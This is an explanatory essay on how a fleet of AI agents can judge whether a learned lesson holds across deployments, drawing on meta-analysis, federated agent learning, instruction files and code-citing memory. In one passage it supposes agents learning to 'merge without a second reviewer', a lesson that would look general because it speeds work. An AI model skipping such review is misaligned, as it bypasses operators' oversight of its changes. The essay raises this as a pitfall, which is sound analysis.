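Microcredit, or small loans to poor households, is a well-studied case. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, fitted a hierarchical, or nested, model to household data from seven trials in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. Access to loans raised business profit by an estimated average of about $7 every two weeks, adjusted for local prices, with a 95% interval from −$3 to $24.50. Households without the extra access had average profits of about $95 over the same period.

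For the next comparable place, the model gave a 25% chance that profits would fall, a 50% chance of a gain between $0 and $11, and a 25% chance of a larger gain. The 95% range was almost three times as wide as the one from an ordinary regression that assumed the same effect everywhere. That regression also found statistically significant effects on business revenue and on spending on "temptation goods", but neither was significant once the model allowed effects to differ between places.

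On average across outcomes and measures, about 60% of the variation between the trials' estimates was sampling error, so the countries' responses to microcredit differed less than the raw estimates did. But their baselines, the average outcomes in the control groups, had almost nothing in common according to the model. This is somewhat encouraging for a fleet, because two companies with very different success rates may still benefit similarly from a lesson.

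Most of the remaining differences came from households with previous business experience. The effect on their profit was larger on average but varied widely, whereas it was almost exactly zero in every country for households without experience. Researchers on the Indian trial had found a large benefit for experienced households, and an analyst with only their data might have taken it for a general rule. In some of the other countries the effect on these households was negligible, and in others it appeared large and negative.

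Results across many kinds of programme are less encouraging. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, collected 635 evaluations of 20 types of programme, from school meals to mosquito nets. For the median combination of programme and outcome, the chance of correctly predicting whether a similar study would find a positive or negative effect was 67%, compared with 50% from guessing. The typical error in predicting the size of the effect was 2.15 times the average effect. Only a few combinations reached 90% for direction, including mosquito nets against malaria and text-message reminders for attendance. For most microfinance outcomes, predictions of direction were only slightly better than guessing.

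These figures come from pre-publication slides. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, gives the published figures as 61% for direction and about 249% error for size.

Vivalt attributes only 9% of the observed variation to sampling error, compared with Meager's 60%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of studies, since Vivalt included observational ones and Meager used only randomized trials. But the percentage also depends on the size of the studies. If a lesson's true τ is 4 points, sampling error accounts for half the variation when each deployment's standard error is 4 points, but only 6% when it is 1 point, even though the lesson is equally general in both cases. A fleet should therefore look at τ, in the units its operators care about, rather than the percentage of variation due to sampling error.

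### Deployments that differ in known ways

The model treats the deployments as *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any results, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. Swapping the deployments' names would not change the analyst's expectations. Meager notes that predictions for a new place hold only if it is exchangeable with the places already studied, and leaves each policymaker to judge whether it is.

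An operator would have to make the same judgement for a fleet, and has reason to doubt that new customers resemble old ones. Vivalt (2020), the published version of the same study, reports that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size. A fleet's first deployments may be like the charities' programmes, with the developer's engineers watching closely and fixing problems. A lesson that works well there may help less in the hundredth deployment, which no engineers are watching.

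If the analyst knows about a difference that matters, the model can include it. Deployments then need to be exchangeable only after allowing for that difference. Suppose lesson B is "run the tests one at a time", and only the first and fourth deployments have tests that share a database. Adding that condition to the model gives an effect of 29 points where tests share a database and −1.75 points where they don't. The remaining variation is no more than chance would produce, so the estimate of τ² falls from 240.7 to zero. Heterogeneity therefore depends on what the model includes as well as on the lesson. Vivalt makes this point in a comment on the online discussion *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, where she describes τ² as the variation that a particular model leaves unexplained.

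With few deployments, however, a condition can easily fit the results by chance. If half of all companies have some irrelevant feature, the chance that it divides six deployments exactly as lesson B's results do is one in 32. If a fleet records 100 such features, about three of them will fit perfectly on average.

The economists ran into the same limit. Meager had seven trials and at least seven plausible explanations for their differences, so she used a method that could only rank the explanations by how well they predicted the effects. Interest rates, loan sizes and whether lenders targeted women ranked above the design of the trial. Vivalt tried the single best-fitting characteristic for each programme and outcome. For the effect of deworming on children's weight, this reduced τ² from 0.36 to 0.12, but Vivalt had only nine studies with which to identify that characteristic. For the effect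 of cash transfers on school attendance, τ² hardly changed.

### Too few deployments to measure τ²

Six deployments can give a reasonable estimate of an average, but estimating how much the deployments vary (τ) is much harder. Lesson B's results are compatible, at the 95% level, with any τ between about 9 and 39 points. Adding deployments narrows this range slowly. When Higgins and colleagues reanalysed 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks, they estimated τ² at 0.023, with a 95% interval from 0.000024 to 0.196.

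A τ² estimate of zero is the most dangerous result for a fleet because it looks like proof that a lesson is general. The table shows how often the method above would produce this estimate when a lesson's true τ and each deployment's standard error are both 4 points.

| Deployments tested | Chance of estimating τ² as zero |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39% |
| 6 | 22% |
| 20 | 4% |

Lesson A is safer than most lessons with an estimated τ of zero, because its six results are unusually close together. The largest τ compatible with them is about 2.2 points, and even with that τ the prediction interval would stay above zero, at about 0.4 to 16.6.

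The multiplier in the prediction interval is meant to cover this uncertainty, but *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes it as an ad hoc adjustment that also assumes normally distributed effects. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution even when such intervals contain the new effect about as often as they should on average.

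A Bayesian version of the model handles the problem more directly. It starts with a prior, a statement of which values of τ are plausible, and averages over the values that remain plausible after seeing the data. For the task-switching studies, this widened the prediction interval from [−0.01, 0.74] to [−0.12, 0.84]. The choice of prior matters, though, because a different prior, also meant to express ignorance, gave an interval of [−0.008, 0.73].

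A fleet has an advantage here over an economist with seven trials, because it may have thousands of lessons and can use those with plenty of data to learn what values of τ are normal for each type. If lessons about public web services nearly always have a τ below 3 points, that is a sensible starting point for a new one. If lessons about naming files usually have a τ of 20 or more, two good results for another naming lesson shouldn't count for much. Someone still has to decide which type a lesson belongs to, and a convention that looks like a technical error would get the wrong prior.

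### Agents that choose when to use a lesson

The examples so far assumed that the fleet assigned the lesson to tasks at random. In ordinary work, the agent chooses when to use it. Suppose a lesson truly adds 8 points at two companies. At the first, the agent uses it mostly on routine tasks, which succeed 6 points more often anyway. At the second, the agent tries it only after two failures, on tasks that succeed 12 points less often. Comparing tasks with and without the lesson gives an effect of 14 points at the first company and −4 at the second. The model would estimate large heterogeneity, and the fleet would keep a general lesson local.

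Higgins and colleagues separate these two sources of variation as

measured effect = true effect + bias

and want to predict only the first part. They add that in practice it can be difficult to tell one from the other. The usual model also lets any bias that the studies have in common pass straight into the average. For a fleet, that is the worse case. Copies of one model probably have similar habits, so if they all save the lesson for routine tasks, every deployment will report about 14 points. The estimate of τ² will be zero, and the fleet will be confidently wrong about the size of the benefit.

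Assigning the lesson at random prevents this. The fleet should then compare tasks where the agent had the lesson with tasks where it didn't, regardless of whether the agent followed the lesson, because following it is still the agent's choice. Meager likewise measured the effect of access to microcredit rather than the effect of borrowing.

In this comparison, the fleet should count only tasks in which a service refused a request, whether or not the agent had the retry lesson. Suppose the lesson adds 40 points to such tasks, which make up 5% of tasks at one company and 50% at another. Averaged over all tasks, the effect is 2 points at the first company and 20 at the second, even though the lesson works equally well at both and is just needed more often at the second.

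Even a perfect experiment measures only the outcome that the fleet records. The lesson "merge without a second reviewer" would probably make agents finish sooner at every company, so its average effect would be large and τ² close to zero. The model does not represent the fact that only one operator allowed such merges, so this lesson might look like the most general of the four from the coding fleet.

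### Effects that come in kinds

A normal distribution suits effects that vary by degree, such as how much time a tip saves. It suits conventions less well because they differ in kind. For example, a company either links branches to tickets or doesn't, so a rule about linking them either fits or breaks something.

The normal model fits Lesson B poorly because the results form two groups, one near 29 points and one near −2, with nothing between. The model's best estimate for a new deployment is 8.5 points, an effect that no company has measured and probably none will. It gives a 39% chance that the effect will be between 5 and 25 points, where none of the six results lies. It also gives a 68% chance of a benefit, though only two of the six companies clearly benefited.

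Partial pooling has the same weakness when a company has little data. Suppose a seventh company measures an effect of 25 with a standard error of 12. The model gives the fleet average a weight of 37% and estimates the effect at 18.8. But if there are only two kinds of company, the true effect is either 29 or −2. Given the measurement, 29 is about six times as likely as −2, even after accounting for the fact that companies with an effect of −2 are more common.

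Higgins and colleagues mention mixture distributions, which allow for studies that belong to unknown groups. They also warn that very flexible distributions can produce unhelpful predictions, because the shape of these distributions depends heavily on which studies are in the sample. Here, two groups look obvious from six deployments only because the gap between them is so much wider than the standard error of 4 points. With a standard error of 15, the groups would overlap and the same six deployments might look like ordinary variation.

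Plotting the result from each deployment in a fleet is an easy check that should come before any formula. If τ is large, the operator should not share the lesson with the whole fleet, and the plot may show whether to look for a missing condition.

### Averaging without measuring the differences

No published system appears to fit a hierarchical model to agents' lessons. The closest work combines what agents learn in different places without estimating how much the places differ.

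Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fed-SE*, train agents in five environments: a grid world with spoken-style instructions, an online shop, a crafting game, a maze and the word game Wordle. The agents store what they learn in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. In each of 20 rounds:

1. Each agent attempts tasks in its own environment and keeps the successful attempts.
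2. It trains its adapter on all the successes it has collected so far.
3. A server averages the five adapters, with equal weight for each.
4. Every agent replaces its adapter with the average and starts the next round from there.

The records of the attempts never leave their environment, which suits companies that can't share them. In mixed-effects terms, step 3 estimates something like β, step 4 discards the local deviations, and nothing in the method corresponds to τ².

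When Chen and colleagues weighted each adapter by its number of successful attempts instead of equally, average success fell from 66.1% to 59.8%, which they attribute to the easier environments dominating. A mixed-effects model would also move toward equal weights as the true effects vary more between deployments. It weights each deployment by 1/(s² + τ²), where s is the deployment's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across deployments. If two deployments have standard errors of 1 and 4 points, the first counts 16 times as much when τ is zero but only 1.06 times as much when τ is 15.5.

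| Success rate | Grid world | Shop | Crafting | Maze | Wordle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone, on fixed examples | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Averaged adapters, on fixed examples | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Fed-SE | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Chen and colleagues report average success of 0.66 for Fed-SE and 0.56 for averaged adapters trained on fixed examples, though the simple means of the five scores are 0.61 and 0.45. The gain is weak evidence about sharing, because both methods average their adapters and only Fed-SE learns from new attempts. The first two rows make a better comparison. Averaging raised success in four environments and lowered it in the shop by 7 points. Fed-SE recovered most of that loss but still did slightly worse there than an agent trained alone, which Chen and colleagues attribute to how specialized shopping is. The experiment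 has no agent that learns from its own new attempts without averaging, so it can't show how much of Fed-SE's large gain in the maze came from the other environments.

Chen and colleagues argue that averaging cancels what is specific to one environment and keeps what all of them share. This works only if the local effects point in different directions. If one environment raises a weight by 29 and the other four don't change it, the average still rises by 5.8, which is too little for the first environment and too much for the rest. Keeping a local adapter alongside the shared one would preserve each environment's deviation from the average, much as the separate partner modules in Shih and colleagues' games preserved each partner's conventions.

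Written lessons are easier to fit a model to because the fleet can give or withhold them one at a time. But most systems don't record the necessary data. MemCo's votes, for example, cover only episodes in which the agent took the action, so there is no baseline to compare them with. Mubit's trial compares runs with and without a lesson, but its documentation describes a single comparison rather than one for each company. A fleet would have to record the deployment, whether the situation arose, whether the agent had the lesson, and how the task ended.

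It would also need many runs. The six deployments in the example used 2,400 for each lesson, far more than a rare situation will ever produce. How the fleet spreads runs across deployments also matters, for the same reason that repeated episodes in one deployment add little to a count of confirmations. If the same 2,400 runs were spread over 60 deployments, with 40 in each, the individual results would be very noisy, with standard errors of about 12.6 points. But for a lesson as variable as B, the standard error of the average would fall from 6.5 points to 2.6, and the fleet would have 60 deployments instead of six to estimate τ from.

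## What should happen to a lesson that holds in only some deployments?

In the example of lesson B, running the tests one at a time clearly helped two of the six deployments. Sharing the lesson with all six would slow down tests in the other four without any benefit, but keeping it only where an agent first learned it would leave the other company with a shared database still getting false failures.

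The fleet could instead look for the group of deployments where the lesson holds and share it only with them, or look for the condition that makes it hold and attach that condition to the lesson. Here the group is the first and fourth deployments, and the condition is a shared database. Results alone can reveal a group before anyone knows why the lesson holds there. A condition usually takes more work to find, but an agent at a company the fleet has never served can check it on its first day.

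### Finding the group

FedWorld, the rule-sharing system that Hou proposes, looks for groups. Agents in each deployment keep their detailed records private and translate what they learn into rules with a common vocabulary. One shop's software may call an action "void order" and another's "cancel purchase", and without the translation the server couldn't tell that these are the same action. The server also checks whether the rules' conditions are compatible, because two rules about cancelling orders may apply to different situations.

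For each rule, the server then calculates the support rate described earlier, which counts only eligible deployments, those where the rule's precondition can occur. It also calculates a contradiction rate, the fraction of eligible deployments whose experience contradicts the rule. It uses the two rates to give the rule one of four labels:

- **Shared:** the evidence supports the rule across the fleet.
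- **Cluster-specific:** the evidence supports it within a group of deployments.
- **Private:** only the deployment it came from supports it.
- **Unresolved:** the evidence doesn't justify any of the other labels.

In Hou's experiments, a rule needed at least three supporting deployments, at least 60% support and at most 10% contradiction. Suppose 12 shops can cancel an order after shipment, and eight of them give refunds while four give store credit. The rule "cancelling gives a refund" has 67% support, but its 33% contradiction rate is too high for the whole fleet. If the server groups the shops by refund policy, the rule has full support in one group and becomes cluster-specific there. If it groups them by country and every country has both kinds of shop, the rule stays unresolved. The result depends on the grouping, and Hou's description of the method doesn't specify how the server should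 form the groups.

Under these thresholds, a single contradiction blocks a rule when fewer than ten deployments are eligible. But in a fleet of five, a rule with three supporters passes even if the other two deployments have never tried it, and three confirmations are weak evidence that a rule is general.

When an agent needs to predict what an action will do, it first checks its own deployment's rules and normally uses what it finds. If they don't cover the action, it consults rules from other deployments whose labels fit its own. If it finds no suitable rule there either, it uses a weaker local guess or makes no prediction. The server keeps unresolved rules in case more evidence arrives, but withholds them from agents.

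With this order, agents at the four shops that give store credit won't replace their own shop's policy with the majority's once they have learned it. But they will also keep local rules that have become wrong, so Hou's fuller description of the method adds a reliability score for local rules. An agent can then look elsewhere when its own evidence is weak.

### What the FedWorld experiments found

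Hou tested FedWorld on 11 simulated customer-service deployments, six with retail policies and five with airline policies, and on 12 simulated households with different rules about objects and rooms. The main test was whether it could predict an action's effect. The table compares FedWorld with two alternatives, one that uses only a deployment's own records and one that pools every deployment's rules without checking them.

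| Test cases | Own records | Everything pooled | FedWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service: gaps that other deployments could fill | 71.2% | 79.4% | 83.6% |
| Customer service: target agrees with the majority | 73.1% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Customer service: target differs from the majority | 69.4% | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| Households: gaps that other deployments could fill | 57.4% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Households: target agrees with the majority | 70.4% | 90.6% | 92.2% |
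| Households: target differs from the majority | 65.3% | 43.1% | 68.1% |

Unchecked pooling helped deployments that were like the majority and seriously damaged those that weren't. FedWorld kept nearly all of the benefit and avoided the damage. But in the minority cases, it beat local records by only 2.8 percentage points in both benchmarks. The reported scores are consistent with totals of 72 customer-service cases and 144 household cases, so that advantage is probably about two customer-service cases and four household cases.

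The experiment also leaves it unclear how much the four labels contribute. A version that matched related rules but ignored scope scored 61.1% and 49.3% on the minority cases. FedWorld differs from that version by adding the labels and giving priority to local rules. That priority alone would stop the majority from overwriting what a deployment already knows, but no method in the main comparison gives local rules priority without using the labels.

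Better predictions led agents to complete more tasks. Agents using FedWorld completed 62.4% of customer-service tasks, compared with 51.2% for those using their own records and 54.8% for those using the unchecked pool. For household tasks, the figures were 59.3%, 44.7% and 48.6%. Hou repeated the experiments with five different divisions of the data and found the same pattern.

The method assumes that an action always has the same effect under the same conditions. Hou acknowledges this limit, and it matters for a lesson such as waiting and retrying, which may succeed four times in five at every company. Each company would then supply both supporting and contradicting observations, and the server might misclassify chance failures as a difference between companies.

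### When withholding rules is worth it

Any filter of this kind will sometimes withhold a rule that would have helped. The earlier formula for the balance is

net transfer = (1 − β)p₊ − αp₋

As before, p₊ and p₋ are the fractions of cases that rules from elsewhere could correct or spoil. The filter withholds good rules at rate β and lets unsuitable ones through at rate α. (This β is not the average effect from the mixed-effects model.)

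Take the earlier example again, with p₊ at 0.30 and p₋ at 0.10, but with filters that are better at stopping unsuitable rules.

| Filter | α | β | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Withholds a fifth of the good rules | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.23 |
| Withholds three-tenths | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Withholds two-fifths | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17 |

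All three filters stop nine unsuitable rules out of ten, yet only one of them beats having no filter. In general, a filter is worthwhile if

β < (1 − α)p₋/p₊

which is 0.3 in this example. If conflicts were rarer, with p₋ at 0.02, the same filter could afford to withhold only 6% of the good rules. If each spoiled case did three times as much harm as a corrected case did good, the limit would rise from 30% to 90%. A fleet therefore has reason to filter strictly where deployments often disagree or mistakes are expensive, and loosely elsewhere.

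Hou assumes that every suitable rule an agent receives corrects its mistake, and that a correct prediction goes wrong only when the agent receives an unsuitable rule. A real agent may ignore a suitable rule or misapply it. Estimating α and β also requires a set of lessons whose true scope is already known.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Before they had agents, software engineers faced a similar question when they tried to use past projects to predict which parts of a program were likely to contain bugs and how much work a new project would take. In *Local vs Global Models for Effort Estimation and Defect Prediction*, Menzies, Butcher and colleagues (2011) attributed unstable advice about what works best to the many regions of the data that differed from the whole.

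The follow-up, *Local versus Global Lessons for Defect Prediction and Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Butcher and colleagues, 2013), compared rules learned from all the data, from single projects, and from automatically built clusters of similar records from different projects. The rules learned from clusters were the best. The researchers advise ignoring the existing divisions between sources, clustering all the data, and learning from the clusters nearest to the case at hand.

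For a fleet, this suggests that grouping projects by company may be the wrong choice. In the earlier example, tests shared a database in 80% of company A's projects and 20% of company B's. The lesson about tests would fit a group of the shared-database projects from both companies better than it fits either company. But the advice to ignore existing divisions doesn't work for conventions. Employees of one company name their branches alike because they work together, so the company is the right group for the branch rule, even if a similar codebase elsewhere uses another scheme. A fleet therefore can't use one fixed grouping for both lessons.

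Later studies found that clustering is less dependable than the 2013 result suggests. In *Towards Improving Statistical Modeling of Software Engineering Data* (Bettenburg, Nagappan and Hassan, 2015), building a separate model for each cluster gave prediction errors up to three times lower than using one model for all the data. But the benefit depended on the clustering method and its settings, and it disappeared for a dataset of social measures that didn't divide into clear clusters. When the researchers assigned records to clusters at random, the separate models fitted the data they were built on better than the single model did, but predicted new data considerably worse. A single model that allowed relationships to change across the data did best on four of five datasets.

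Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) then tested clustering in *Global vs. local models for cross-project defect prediction*, predicting defects in a project that had contributed no data. A fleet's next customer is in the same position. Clustering made only a minor difference.

Groups, like conditions, can fit the results by chance. Suppose 12 deployments fall into four groups of three, and a lesson has an independent 50% chance of working in each deployment. The chance that it works in all three members of at least one group is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%.

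Grouping deployments also divides the evidence. By the earlier calculation, ruling out a failure rate of 20% or more takes 14 unanimous confirmations. A fleet of 60 deployments could collect that many for a general lesson, but if it is divided into six groups of ten, no group can reach 14 on its own. Partial pooling between the groups would help, but it requires assuming that they have something in common.

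Finally, a group helps with a new company only once the fleet can tell whether the company belongs to it. A short trial may settle this, such as the ten parallel runs in the earlier example. If a third of companies have tests that share a database, and all ten runs pass at the new company, the probability that its tests share a database falls from 33% to about 1.5%. The branch rule can't be tested this way, because a company may accept a badly named branch without complaint and only later find that the work is missing from its reports.

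### Attaching a condition

If a context tag names a condition that an agent can check, the agent can tell whether a lesson applies at a company without trying it there. Tags also keep irrelevant lessons out of the agent's prompt, which matters because MemCo's agents did worse when they received many unfiltered records. The system has to record the condition when an agent learns the lesson and check it before another agent applies the lesson.

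Software can automatically record some conditions, such as the repository, the folder, the programming language and the version of each tool. These records are accurate, but they cover only what a developer thought to log. The agent can record other conditions, including the cause it believes it has found, but it may be wrong. A person who knows the system can correct either kind of record.

A program can check whether a lesson applies by comparing a stored value with the current one, for example to see whether both repositories use Python. Or the agent can inspect its surroundings, for example by reading the test settings to see whether every test connects to the same database. Inspection takes longer and the agent can make mistakes, but it works for conditions that nobody listed in advance.

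### Instruction files in repositories

The most common context tag is a file's location. Many repositories contain a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads when working there. Some tools also let developers attach instructions to a particular folder or type of file. Developers set the scope of the instructions by choosing where to put the file, and the software checks whether the agent is working within that scope, but nothing checks whether the instructions are still correct.

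*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help. The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. They ran four combinations of coding software and model on these tasks with the developers' file, with a file the agent had generated, and with no file. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from well-known repositories.

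With the developers' files, agents solved 2.4% more of the tasks on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files slightly lowered the success rate on both sets of tasks, again within the range of chance, and raised the cost by 20% on one set and 23% on the other. Agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the generated ones.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used tools specific to one repository 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for unusual local practices and recommend leaving out anything an agent could find in the repository.

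A smaller experiment in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success. Two agents attempted up to 17 tasks from three repositories, three times in each condition. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without the instruction file and 55.6% with it, while Codex solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The experiment could have missed a large benefit, since Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points.

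The lesson about tests has a close parallel in one of Khatri's repositories, whose file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text on demand. Its average working time fell from 2,689 seconds to about 2,050. Its solutions weren't correct more often, and Codex's working time didn't change. Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment and could compare the counts on only four tasks, so the pattern needs further testing.

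Other studies differ on the benefits and drawbacks of instruction files. Khatri describes one by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with these files finished faster and wrote less text, while *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of the files, calls the results of controlled studies mixed. Whatever their results, these studies are poor evidence about local conventions because they judge an agent by whether its code passes hidden tests. Code on a wrongly named branch passes just as easily, so a file that gets every branch name right would appear to have no effect.

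### Memories that cite the code

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, writes its own notes about a repository and rechecks them before use. GitHub (2026), in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, gives an example in which the assistant notices that a version number has to match in three files. It stores four things:

- the subject, which is keeping the version number synchronized;
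- the fact that the number must match in all three places;
- citations to the exact line in each file;
- the reason, which is that a mismatch can break the connection between programs.

When an agent starts work in the repository, it receives the most recent notes. Before applying one, it reads the cited lines in the current version of the code. If they contradict the note or no longer exist, its instructions encourage it to store a corrected note. If the lines support the note and the note is useful, the agent can store it again to keep it fresh.

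According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot creates notes about a repository only in response to people who can change its code, and uses them only in that repository. It deletes a note that goes unused for 28 days. It stores each user's personal preferences separately and applies them across repositories.

| | Instruction file | Copilot's note about a repository | Pooled lesson with a condition |
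|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Usually a developer, sometimes an agent | An agent | An agent, possibly with a reviewer |
| Where it applies | The repository or folder that contains it | The repository where the agent learned it | Anywhere the condition holds |
| Check before use | Location | Location, then the cited lines of code | The condition itself |
| Can it help a new company? | Only if someone copies it | No | Yes, if the agent there can check the condition |

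GitHub tested the checks by planting false notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines. It reports that agents noticed the contradictions and corrected the notes in every case. In trials with real users, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews rose from 75% to 77%. These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes. Because they compare memory with no memory, they can't show whether confining notes to one repository works better than sharing some of them.

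Checking citations catches a note whose evidence no longer exists, but is less useful against a note that drew the wrong conclusion from real evidence. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) claims that "stale or inaccurate context is never used", but the check can't guarantee that. Suppose a note about running tests in sequence cites the line that contains the database's address. If the team then adds a setting in another file that gives each test its own database, the note is outdated but still passes because the cited line hasn't changed.

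Keeping every note in its repository prevents over-promotion between companies, but it also prevents sharing, so an agent has to learn again in each repository to wait when a service refuses a request. The notes' citations to lines of code wouldn't help at another company, whose code doesn't contain those lines. A pooled lesson would need to describe what to look for, such as "check the test settings for one database address that all tests use".

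### When the tag names the wrong thing

Suppose an agent learns to run a repository's tests one at a time, and the software automatically tags the lesson with the repository's name. The tag accurately records where the agent learned the lesson, but the lesson works because the tests share a database, which the tag doesn't record.

Suppose a fleet of agents works in 100 repositories. Tests share a database in 30 of them. Sixty of the repositories use Python, including 24 of the 30 with a shared test database.

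| Tag on the lesson | Repositories it helps | Repositories that miss out | Repositories it slows for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| This repository | 1 | 29 | 0 |
| Python | 24 | 6 | 36 |
| Shared database, judged perfectly | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared database, judged correctly 90% of the time | 27 | 3 | 7 |

A tag that names the cause of the problem does much better than an accurate tag for something else, such as the programming language, even when agents misjudge the cause in one repository in ten. Most of the repositories the Python tag selects don't need the lesson, although the tag looks reasonable because 40% of Python repositories have the problem and only 15% of the others do.

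The fleet's logs often omit the cause. If they record languages and tool versions but not how tests use databases, a search of those logs can find only the nearest substitute, which here is Python. The agent's written explanation of why the lesson worked may then be the only record of the cause.

A condition can also be correct but incomplete. Some test suites share a database safely because each test undoes its changes before another test can read them. The lesson would slow those suites for no benefit, so the fleet would need to add an exception. If the fleet offers the lesson only where the tag applies, it is unlikely to discover where else the lesson helps, such as where tests interfere with each other through a temporary file. It could occasionally offer the lesson elsewhere, at least where a failed trial would waste only a few minutes.

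### Tags that go out of date or become too narrow

A tag can stay accurate after its lesson stops being useful. If a company switches from a shared test database to a separate one for each test, the repository's name stays the same, so agents still receive the old lesson. A stored value such as "database: shared" has the same problem unless something updates it. The fleet avoids this by storing the condition as a check that the agent runs each time, so the lesson stops applying when the setup changes.

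Agents don't reliably notice by themselves that an instruction is out of date. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports Xu and Wu's finding that Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices, even though the code contradicted it. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the share of choices that agreed with the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. A small change to the prompt can make a large difference, at least when the evidence is in the code and the agent has reason to look.

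Software outside the model can make some checks more dependable. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also describes ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in instruction files into automatic checks. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules when the system enforced them, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Higher compliance is a benefit only while the rules are right.

Expiry dates remove outdated lessons even if nobody notices they are wrong, but they also remove lessons that are rarely needed. If a lesson is needed at unpredictable times, once every 60 days on average, Copilot's limit of 28 unused days gives it about a 63% chance of being deleted before its next use. An agent may have to keep relearning how to close the accounts at the end of a quarter, for example. Rechecking the condition such a lesson depends on is a better way to decide whether to keep it than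 looking at its age.

Each condition added to a lesson makes a wrong application less likely, but it also reduces the number of places where the lesson can help. Suppose a lesson has ten conditions, such as the operating system, the language version and the name of the test software, and half of all repositories meet each one independently. Only one repository in 1,024 meets all ten. If nine of the conditions are irrelevant, the lesson looks like a general rule but is almost as local as one labeled with a single repository's name.

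The remedy is to remove conditions and see whether the lesson still works. If it works equally well on two operating systems, the fleet can drop the operating system as a condition. With many conditions and few trials, the fleet will sometimes drop one that matters, so it makes sense to start with those with no plausible connection to the lesson and to drop conditions more slowly where a mistake would do serious harm.

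### Keeping contradictory records

When two deployments report conflicting results, a simple memory system may keep the newest or most common record and delete the other. The fleet then loses the evidence it needs to find the condition that explains the difference. If agents at one shop report that cancelling gives a refund and agents at another report store credit, the disagreement is the first sign that the shops' policies differ.

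*StateFuse* (Li and Luo, 2026) proposes a memory system that keeps both records when two conflict. Each record has a subject, a property, a value and links to its evidence, and is never overwritten. If two active records give different values for a property that should have only one, the system presents them together as a conflict. Whoever reads the memory for a task can then choose a value or decline to choose, and neither decision changes the stored records. To correct a mistake, an agent adds a retraction, which leaves the original visible in the history.

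A retraction can target one record or every record that makes the same claim. The broader kind works even when the agent making the correction doesn't know the original's identifier, and it cancels copies that arrive later. In Li and Luo's tests, old claims returned in 23.1% of cases when corrections used only exact identifiers, and never returned with the broader kind.

Keeping both records didn't make answers more accurate. On 282 questions about conflicting facts, StateFuse scored 97.5%, and so did a system that kept only the latest value. The latest value was usually the right one in that benchmark. When Li and Luo made StateFuse decline to answer close conflicts, accuracy fell to 64.9% and wrong answers fell to 2.1%. It lost about 92 right answers to avoid about one wrong one, which is a poor trade unless wrong answers are very harmful.

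Declining to choose between conflicting values was more useful when the agent could then investigate. In a simulated task where every system could make the same number of checks before acting, those that preserved conflicts and held back when unsure succeeded every time. The system that kept a single value succeeded 60% of the time and acted confidently on a wrong value in the other 40%. A plain list of all the values did as well as StateFuse, so the benefit comes from keeping the disagreement visible rather than from StateFuse's design.

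Li and Luo's conflicts come from copies and branches of one agent's work, where at most one value is normally right. But records of two companies' branch names can both be right. Whether StateFuse would present them as a conflict depends on what subject the fleet gives each record. If the subject includes the company's name, the records concern different things and are both kept without a warning. If both have the subject "branch names", they conflict, and a reader can see that the records are missing something.

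Filing lessons by company is safer for agents at work, because each gets only its own company's scheme. It also limits the effect of retractions. If a fleet files the claim "branches carry ticket numbers" under a common subject, and one company's agent cancels every record of it after that company changes its scheme, the fleet loses the claim for all the companies where it is still true. But to learn a lesson's scope, the fleet needs to compare records without the company's name. It should therefore keep the name as a separate field that it can include when giving lessons to working agents and leave out when comparing records.

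## Which decisions about scope need a human reviewer?

People know some things about a lesson's scope that no log contains. A developer at the company that names branches after tickets knows that her team chose the scheme and could have chosen another, but she doesn't know whether other companies use it. The administrator of the shared pool can see how many deployments use the scheme, but not why. If 30 of 60 deployments put ticket numbers in branch names, the 30 teams may have chosen the scheme separately, copied it from one template, or bought a tool that rejects any other name.

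Other lessons, such as the one about merging, need a decision from the operator as well as facts.

### Reviewing a lesson where it arrives

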